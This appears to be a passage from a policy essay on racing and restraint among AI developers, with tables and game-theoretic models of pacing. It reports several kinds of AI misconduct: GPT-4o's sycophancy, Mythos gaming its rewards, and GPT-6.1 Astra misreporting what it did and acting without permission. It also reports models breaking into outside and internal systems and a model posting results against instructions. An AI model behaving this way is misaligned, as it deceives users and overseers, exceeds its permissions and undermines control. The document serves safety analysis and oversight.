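A developer could ignore rivals and judge a model only by whether its own users are happier than before, but this absolute standard can also go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and within days began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them even when their ideas were bad or dangerous.

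OpenAI explained the mistake in two posts soon afterward. It had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes reward an answer because it is pleasant. OpenAI believed that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the one that kept sycophancy in check. It then tried the new version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

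That explanation doesn't involve any rival's score. The thumbs-up data had the same weakness as the Arena's votes, because both measure what people like at first sight, which a model can learn to provide without becoming more helpful. But OpenAI could change its own standard without waiting for Google or Anthropic. It said it would start testing for sycophancy before releases and would block a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even if user trials looked good.

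## Do a developer's own fixed goals relieve the pressure to race?

Whether a developer's own fixed goal relieves the pressure to race depends on what the goal requires. OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher requires staff to build something, while a safety goal requires them to wait until a model is safe enough. A developer can also tighten its own standard without waiting for a competitor, as OpenAI could after GPT-4o became sycophantic. Anthropic measures how much of its research AI now does, which tracks progress but doesn't set a target. In each case, it also matters whether the developer has fixed a standard or a date, whether it has ever given up something valuable to meet the goal, whether the people under pressure can change the goal, and whether money depends on it.

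### An automated intern by September

Altman announced two research goals in a livestream in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI would have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal by its own measurements.

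While the intern carries out well-defined tasks, the researcher that OpenAI plans for 2028 would work under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment, which is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI published several measurements of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves:

| What OpenAI measured | Result | Why it is hard to interpret |
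|---|---|---|
| Agents' total running time | 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work by mid-August, up from less than one before June | An agent that spends hours stuck also adds to the total |
| Use of AI by the median researcher | More than $600 a day at customers' prices | It measures cost, not results |
| Experiments per active experimenter | The highest since tracking began in January 2025 | OpenAI's computing power also grew |
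| Success on researchers' tasks | Generally rose from January to July | An AI system judged success, and over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks needed human help |

OpenAI's researchers clearly rely on agents a lot. But the company doesn't say what success rate the intern had to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed easily or barely. A goal with a firm date and a loose standard is easy to declare met on time. That may spare the staff a last-minute rush, but it makes meeting the goal less informative.

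Neither research goal is known to have stopped OpenAI from doing something costly, and it's hard to see how either could. OpenAI had already set the second goal when it reached the first. The September deadline doesn't seem to have overridden safety, since OpenAI paused some of its training that summer and still declared the goal met on time. The pause may have slowed progress only a little, or OpenAI may have judged the result generously, and the published figures don't show which.

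OpenAI chose both the definitions and the dates of these goals, so the people under pressure can change them. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with little or no human help. It also says it will slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable, but it hasn't tied the March 2028 date to any particular safety test. On the day OpenAI declared the intern goal met, its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. If he is right, OpenAI may have to move the 2028 date.

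OpenAI's report on the intern doesn't mention whether anyone's pay depends on these goals. Even without bonuses, OpenAI has a commercial reason to pursue them, because an automated researcher could help it build better products and attract investors. This fixed goal does nothing to slow a race, and its deadline could well add to the pressure to race.

### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

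On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates research and development tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

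Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses in the index, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Companies have no standard method for this kind of measurement, and using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A model might overrate work like its own, or a new version might rate the same work differently.

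The index depends heavily on where raters draw the line between "collaborates" (AL3) and "leads" (AL4). More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and only 26% is at AL4, so at least 64% is at AL3. If a slightly more generous rater moved a tenth of that AL3 work up a level, the index would rise from 26% to about 32% without any change in what Claude did. That can't easily explain the whole rise since February, but it's a reason not to read much into small changes. The index also doesn't measure speed. Even if Claude leads 26% of the work, research could be going only a little faster, particularly if people remain the bottleneck in the rest.

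No score on the index obliges Anthropic to slow down. In its safety policy, Anthropic promises to delay only for far more capable models, such as ones that could replace all its researchers. So, as far as is known, the index has not made Anthropic give up anything valuable. Anthropic can also revise the index's method, and investors may like a high score because it suggests that future models will arrive sooner.

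Anthropic also reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. For research done by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic cautioned that some safety research needs a lot of human time and little computing power. The figures cover only one week, so they can't establish a trend. They also predate the company's disclosure at the end of July that its models had broken into outside systems, so they don't show whether Anthropic moved more computing power to safety afterward.

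Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar measurements, which would give the public a better idea of how fast AI is taking over AI research but would also rank the developers against each other. If OpenAI reported 35%, Anthropic's staff would learn that they were behind in a contest where a lead might build on itself. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, showing rivals each other's position could do harm in that kind of contest. For now, the companies' numbers can't be compared, because OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research task, using another system from Epoch AI, and didn't publish a share that AI leads.

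### Thresholds, release bars and safety cases

Safety goals differ from research goals because failing to meet one is a reason to wait. One example is the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

1. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
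2. It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at this level needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

A release bar is a standard that a model must meet before customers can use it, for instance on how reliably it stays within a user's permission. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, and it requires the developer to argue that a model is safe, rather than requiring its safety staff to prove that it's dangerous. An argument for giving a model to a few testers wouldn't justify releasing it to everyone, or letting it run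 freely in the company's own research systems.

These goals set a standard but no date for meeting it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about the company's pause in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing development means giving yourself "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, not accepting a fixed delay.

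In the earlier invented example, fear of being overtaken cut the best testing time from 6.4 weeks to 2.8, because the manager weighed each extra week against that risk. A binding safety bar removes that choice, but the pressure then falls on whoever decides whether the model has passed, and often on whoever can rewrite the bar. OpenAI's own leaders decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the company was already rewriting its framework in August. The changes it has announced since July mostly make the rules stricter, so they aren't evidence of weakening, but the same leaders could loosen the rules later.

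Holding a model back until it meets a safety bar usually costs a developer revenue, but it may help the developer keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior people working on safety and ethics had already left, including Heidecke, the head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, a developer that competes for researchers has commercial reasons both to be careful and to hurry.

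### Holding back in 2026

Both companies gave up something valuable for safety in 2026. The dates of rivals' models come from earlier sections.

| Decision | Standard | Delay | Cost | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Its judgment that the model was too good at finding software flaws for wide release | No wide release at first | Sales forgone, and the first $100 million of partners' usage | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month |
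| OpenAI pauses training after the Hugging Face breach, July and August | Security requirements that it wrote after the breach | Two weeks for its latest models, and until 28 August for its largest run | "Great cost and delays", plus computing power for monitoring | Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models, but paused some training |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions, August and September | The Critical threshold | Several weeks for parts of development and release | Interrupted work for customers, and limited access for cybersecurity users | Anthropic also kept its model without cyber safeguards from the general public |
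| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Staying within the user's permission and reporting honestly | Canceled an October launch | A more capable product it couldn't sell | Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found severe flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers. One of these flaws had escaped notice for 27 years. Mint reported that the company limited access through Project Glasswing, which let software developers use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Apple, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and Google took part. Because Google competes with Anthropic, its participation suggests that the danger was more than marketing.

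Anthropic also had something to gain, because announcing that a model is too powerful to sell is excellent advertising. Participants would eventually pay five times as much for Mythos as for Opus, its predecessor. Anthropic could also afford to wait, since its annualized revenue had just reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. And withholding a model is often temporary. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it later that year.

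Anthropic restricted Mythos just six weeks after it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so a company can hold a model back without a binding written promise. But the danger from Mythos was unusually clear, and a promise matters most when the danger is more open to dispute.

### OpenAI's training pauses

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July 2026 it shut down a service used for training, which it later restored with tighter restrictions. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed.

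No threshold that OpenAI had set in advance triggered the pause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company defined stronger security requirements over the following weeks, including better isolation from the internet and continuous security tests. Monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI waited until the new requirements were in place before restarting its largest planned training run on 28 August, but it had both written the requirements and judged that it met them.

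When a developer restricts one model, it can move the computing power to others. After OpenAI imposed extra restrictions on Astra on 7 August, Astra-class models' use of computing power in the analyzed training fell by 59.2% in a week, while other models' use rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the increase offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and the total fell by only about 2%.

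Research may have slowed by more than 2%, because the other models were probably a less valuable use of the same chips. The initial shutdown in July also sharply reduced the computing power for reinforcement learning. Still, pausing one model does little to slow a whole company, and it could even shift staff to models whose dangers they have studied less.

On 14 August, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 31 August, it revealed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal a pause. The two statements are confusing together but don't quite contradict each other, since Anthropic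 paused particular training environments, not all work on a model. For part of August, both companies were probably slowing down, but only OpenAI had said so.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that one firm's restraint can encourage others to slow down. This secrecy undermines that effect, because a pause that a company reveals weeks later can't reassure its competitors in time. Anthropic has also argued that one lab pausing alone would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

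### The limits on Astra

The Astra restrictions are the best evidence that a fixed threshold can change a developer's behavior before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's framework already had a Critical level. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Astra having reached that level. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model two days later.

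Customers got a more restricted product. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with more defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, even on subjects unrelated to cybersecurity. When this happens in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's developer interface will stop.

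Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI may have worked fast because it had already strengthened its systems after the breach, or its framework may have given it a lot of discretion. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and reasonable people could disagree about what is sufficient. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but other safeguards still had to catch the remaining 8.5%.

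OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model. In a simulated version of the test behind the Hugging Face breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But in a different simulation, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings could be right because the tests differed, but a developer that judges a model mainly by its own tests may think it has fixed a problem when it has fixed only the form of it that appeared in those tests.

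### GPT-6.1 Astra

The next version of Astra was better at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Greek news site Reporter.gr, it was also worse than its predecessor in some ways: it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

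Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, described a trade-off in a statement to CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, not a lazy one that gives up, but a persistent agent may also keep going when it should ask. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and the persistence that made it more useful was closely related to the trait that kept OpenAI from releasing it.

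The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks costly. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. Its revenue then stayed flat through November, though no one can know how much the model would have changed that. Having other models to sell limited the cost. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the company had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its lineup the week before and had more models on the way.

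Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision, but several disliked how OpenAI had reached it. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned against simply training a model to do better on the tests it had failed. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car with brakes that sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate releasing it. But he added that OpenAI hadn't published enough to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI hasn't published that bar, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

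### A standard, or embarrassment?

A skeptic could say that OpenAI paused because of outside scrutiny. The July pause followed a breach at another company. OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent that should have had no internet access reached a public chatbot during a training run. Journalists and politicians were already asking about the behavior of OpenAI's models when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

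The September incident also shows how a company can fall short of its own new rules. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but that the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. If this alert was in that category, OpenAI missed its standard by about two hours. It then went well beyond the standard by stopping all training, testing and use of tools with its most capable models until it added precautions.

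Some of Anthropic's decisions are harder to attribute to embarrassment. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards. In April, it stopped all changes to its main reinforcement-learning environments, the sets of tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including some that rewarded cheating, and returned the faulty ones to use only after fixing them.

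Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring. Its product teams stopped developing most new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet strict criteria before it returned to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. These criteria were fixed goals with no set date, and the company gave up product work to meet them months before the incidents it disclosed in July.

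But Anthropic described all this only at the end of August, when it had a reputation to repair. No one outside the company has published a check of its account. The company also had a business reason to fix its training, because a model that learns to cheat on tasks is a worse product.

Fear of embarrassment makes companies more careful, but it works only if people find out. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model posted its test results online despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later, after it had publicly celebrated the same model's mathematical ability.

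A developer can also honestly meet its own standard and still be wrong. After its models' intrusions, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behavior. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Outside evaluation would be a big improvement on a company evaluating its own models, particularly if the evaluators can publish their disagreements.

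### Before and after a change of goal

The most direct evidence would come from a developer that replaced the goal of leading with a fixed goal while its market stayed much the same. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes doing this in its accounts of the 2026 pauses. Both kept competing while they tightened their safety rules. Meanwhile, their models became better at hacking, incidents became public, and both companies prepared to sell shares. Comparing OpenAI before and after July 2026 would mix the effects of all these changes.

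Anthropic's February rewrite went roughly the other way, making its promises to delay depend more on rivals. Its conduct afterward doesn't look obviously less careful, given the restrictions on Mythos and the April freeze. But this is only one company over a few months, and it might have been even more careful under the old rule. In Keil and colleagues' pricing simulation, people with a definite profit goal were less inclined to chase market share, but a safety bar has to compete with profit.

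### Unreleased but in use

A developer that withholds a model from customers may still use it internally, where it can help with research on its successors. This weakens the case that a release bar slows the race. A strict release bar with unrestricted internal use might slow the competition for sales but barely affect the competition to automate research.

OpenAI has also sometimes limited internal use. It withdrew the model that had posted its results online, then restored it with better safeguards. An OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote that this had come "at expense to internal acceleration." The Critical threshold also covers development. But Anthropic and OpenAI can largely decide for themselves what internal use is safe. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but sets no minimum quality for those practices. The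 regular reports they file with the state are not public, and Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer, "There's no way to know from the outside."

In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Employees who understood what a release could mean feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

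The sources were anonymous and the article is not a survey, so it can't show what share of the staff agrees with them. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But the sources know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, and their concern fits what both companies have admitted about their models' behavior in tests.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered the point about internal use more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic pointed out that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model and used the time to improve security. Its own researchers therefore had to wait for the model too.

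## Could developers agree on one measure and a common limit?

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the rules under which they held models back in 2026, and neither could be sure what its rivals would do in the meantime. A limit shared by every developer would ease that worry. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed such a limit, along with a way to measure how close each developer is to it. His plan has four steps:

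1. Developers report their progress on a common measure, log-perplexity, and on some other measurements.
2. They agree on a first limit and commit themselves not to cross it.
3. They agree on a concrete safety milestone that they must reach before anyone goes further. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.
4. Once they reach the milestone, they move on to a new limit with its own milestone.

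Log-perplexity is a measure of the base model, which is the model a developer has after pretraining and before training it further to answer questions or use tools. Unlike a release bar, a limit on base models would also cover models that are never released to customers.

Pachocki wants a limit soon because he expects AI to speed up its own development. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports his forecast that many fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027, too fast for work on monitoring and alignment to keep up. OpenAI's progress on log-perplexity already accelerated steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only partly to automation.

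### What log-perplexity measures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is minus the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30, so the log-perplexity is 2.30/3, or about 0.77. A perfect predictor would score 0, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. If the model had given the third token a probability of only 0.01, its score would have been 2.23.

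The score's unit depends on the base of the logarithm. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains OpenAI's chart using natural logarithms, which give a score in nats. With base-2 logarithms, the 0.77 in the example would be 1.11.

The table below shows OpenAI's figures. A model would get each score if it gave every correct token the probability in the middle column.

| Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
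|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could reason productively in writing |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Recent models with major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | The range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

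These scores are for computer code from OpenAI's internal codebase, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI keeps this code out of training so that a model can't score well by remembering it. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes an OpenAI employee who called the codebase a very good test set because the company knows it isn't public. But code follows strict rules, and a model that predicts it well may predict a novel or a medical report less well.

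The trend is also uncertain for technical reasons. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

### Would the score catch dangerous progress?

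Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of the measure, which Mint quotes at length. The most important is that reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score might have stopped GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, but it would probably have allowed the reasoning models that drove most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Log-perplexity has since become more informative because OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onward. Pachocki also wants the limits to include other measurements, though he hasn't said which.

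Log-perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Pachocki tracks it because new abilities have appeared as it fell. But he accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation. thezvi questions how much the fall to 0.76 contributed to the breakthroughs in mathematics, because everything else about the models was improving too. Developers could still choose a cautious limit without knowing exactly what would happen past it, but they would have a harder time persuading a company that wants to continue.

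The lowest possible score, or floor, is also unknown. Some of what programmers write is arbitrary, so no model could predict it perfectly. If the floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.30, the same fall would remove only a fifth. As models approach the floor, the same change in score will mean a larger change in ability, so spacing the limits evenly is risky.

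PYMNTS reports another criticism from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a paper from ten months before Pachocki's proposal, makes the same point mathematically. Suppose one model always gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong token 0.6. Its first choice is never right, yet its log-perplexity is 0.92. Another model gives nine out of ten correct tokens a probability of 0.9 but gives the tenth only 0.0001. Its first choice is right 90% of the time, but its log-perplexity is worse, at 1.02. Such extreme cases are unlikely on a large and varied test, so the objection is stronger against ranking two similar models than against tracking one company's progress over years.

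### Comparing one developer with another

Developers use different tokenizers, which affects their scores. Suppose two models predict a 12-letter passage equally well, each giving it an overall probability of 0.1. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into three tokens, that model scores 0.77, as in the earlier example. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into two, that model scores 1.15. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, proposes a correction. Another solution is to divide by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Both models would then score 0.28 on the resulting measure, called bits per byte.

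Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that different labs' scores aren't directly comparable. PYMNTS gives the impression that he was criticizing the proposal, but he said this while fully backing OpenAI's openness. In the same statement, which thezvi reproduces, he reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scores 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two scores can be compared because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use its test set. For comparisons with other labs, Suleyman suggested bits per byte and new test data.

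Scores in a common unit would still depend on training data. A model trained on a lot of code will predict OpenAI's code better than one trained mostly on scientific papers, even if the second model is more dangerous. A fair test would need many kinds of text, and developers would probably argue about how much weight to give each kind.

### One more ranking to win?

A shared score could easily become another leaderboard. Suleyman's first figure already came with a comparison to an OpenAI model, and Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's disclosure helps competitors see more clearly where the company stands. If Google published a score of 0.74, some people at OpenAI would surely want 0.73. They could get it only by improving pretraining, which Pachocki wants to slow.

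thezvi, who wants every frontier developer to publish its scores, thinks they don't need to be comparable across companies at first. What matters most to him is how much each company's score changes from one model to the next. Scores from separate tests would still give outsiders a warning of sudden acceleration, without showing who was ahead.

A developer near a binding limit would want its model to look worse than it is, the reverse of the usual temptation. It could make the model spread its probabilities more evenly, which raises log-perplexity without changing which token the model ranks first. It could also move researchers from pretraining to reasoning, where progress wouldn't count toward the limit.

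Once several developers had reached the limit, though, none could get ahead on this measure without breaking the agreement. They would still compete for customers on price, reliability and everything the score leaves out.

### When would two firms slow down?

An agreement is more likely to last if each developer gains by keeping it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them. In their model:

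1. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its progress so far.
2. A safety threshold, which represents something like the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.
3. Nothing goes wrong while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster may happen at any moment, and the risk can grow with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever.
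4. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's rises. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Two firms that start level at the threshold can race at full speed or pace themselves by moving at speed *g*. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster above the threshold is constant. Racing together instead of pacing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate of each firm's profits. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is smaller than this, racing is better even for the two firms jointly, and they can't sustain pacing. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α. If the risk is larger than (1 − *g*)α, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

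Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the model with α = 2 and β = 1. Those values give these results:

| Risk of disaster per unit of time | Safety advances at half of full speed | Safety advances at 80% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Race | Either |
| 0.45 | Race | Pace |
| 0.9 | Either | Pace |
| 1.2 | Pace | Pace |

Faster safety research encourages restraint because a firm gives up less growth by waiting for it. Greater risk also encourages restraint. Greater patience does so if the risk rises with distance above the threshold.

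An agreement without enforcement could help most in the cases marked "Either". With a risk of 0.9 and safety advancing at half of full speed, two firms that are level would each earn 16% more by pacing than by racing. But in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm that is slightly ahead loses about 1.5% if it slows down while the other keeps racing. Each firm will hold back if it expects the other to, and a public agreement might create that expectation. In the cases marked "Race", the same agreement would collapse unless someone enforced it.

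Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it would have to wait so long for safety to catch up that it would prefer to keep racing. This result is discouraging if today's frontier models are already well ahead of developers' ability to control them.

The model has only two firms, which know exactly where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to exceed it. Real developers disagree about both. A company that thinks the risk is 0.3 will behave differently from one that thinks it is 1.2, even if they face the same danger. Safety also advances by itself in the model, whereas a real pause helps most if developers use it to do safety research. On the other hand, the model's firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if they also cared about the harm to society.

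### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Developers often know about their own internal models long before anyone else does. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a capability and deploying it. A firm can then break the agreement and race for a while before its rival notices. By the time the rival responds, the first firm has a lasting lead.

At high risk, pacing survives any delay, because racing isn't worth the danger even with a head start. At low risk, pacing fails even with no delay. In between, it survives only if the delay is short. With the same α and β, safety advancing at half of full speed, and a discount rate of 3, their formula gives a longest tolerable delay of 0.61 units of time at a risk of 0.9 and 0.20 at a risk of 0.7. The units don't correspond to months, but the comparison shows that pacing is more fragile when the risk is lower.

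This is an argument for letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. If those evaluators can report on internal models, a developer that speeds up loses much of its head start. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as the kind of organization that could do this. Their version with a delay assumes that a model creates no risk until its developer deploys it, which the break-in at Hugging Face contradicts. If it included risk from internal models, firms would have another reason to hold back, but a secret race could also end in disaster before anyone detected it.

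The argument for openness seems to conflict with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which disaster usually becomes more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. The models differ in what a firm can do with the information:

| | *Racing to the Precipice* | *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Each team chooses its safety level once | Each firm can change its speed at any time |
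| What a firm learns about its rival | How capable chance has made it | Whether it has sped up |
| Reward | The winner's AI ends the race | Both firms earn profits until a disaster |
| Use of the information | To cut safety just enough to win | To answer a breach by racing too |

In the first model, a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting its own safety, because there is no later round in which to reward the rival's restraint. In the second, seeing the rival makes a threat credible, which keeps both firms slow.

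The better model for frontier AI depends on whether a developer expects the race to end. Competition for customers continues from one release to the next, so a company that catches a rival cheating can respond. If a developer believes a few months of secret progress would bring a permanent lead in automated research, it won't fear a response that comes after it has won. In that case, evaluators who can see training runs as they happen would be more useful than a number companies publish after each release.

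### What developers have agreed so far

No agreement yet commits any developer to a common limit. The main documents of 2026 ask for quite different things:

| Document | What it asks for | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter, July | American support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI | Nothing |
| Pachocki's "An Alien Mind", 6 September | Argues that labs can't responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer | Nothing |
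| Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", September | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | No shared limit |
| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls, an oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal duty and no limit on capability or speed |
| Pachocki's "Perplexity and Intelligence", 22 November | A common measure, a first limit and a safety milestone | Nothing yet |

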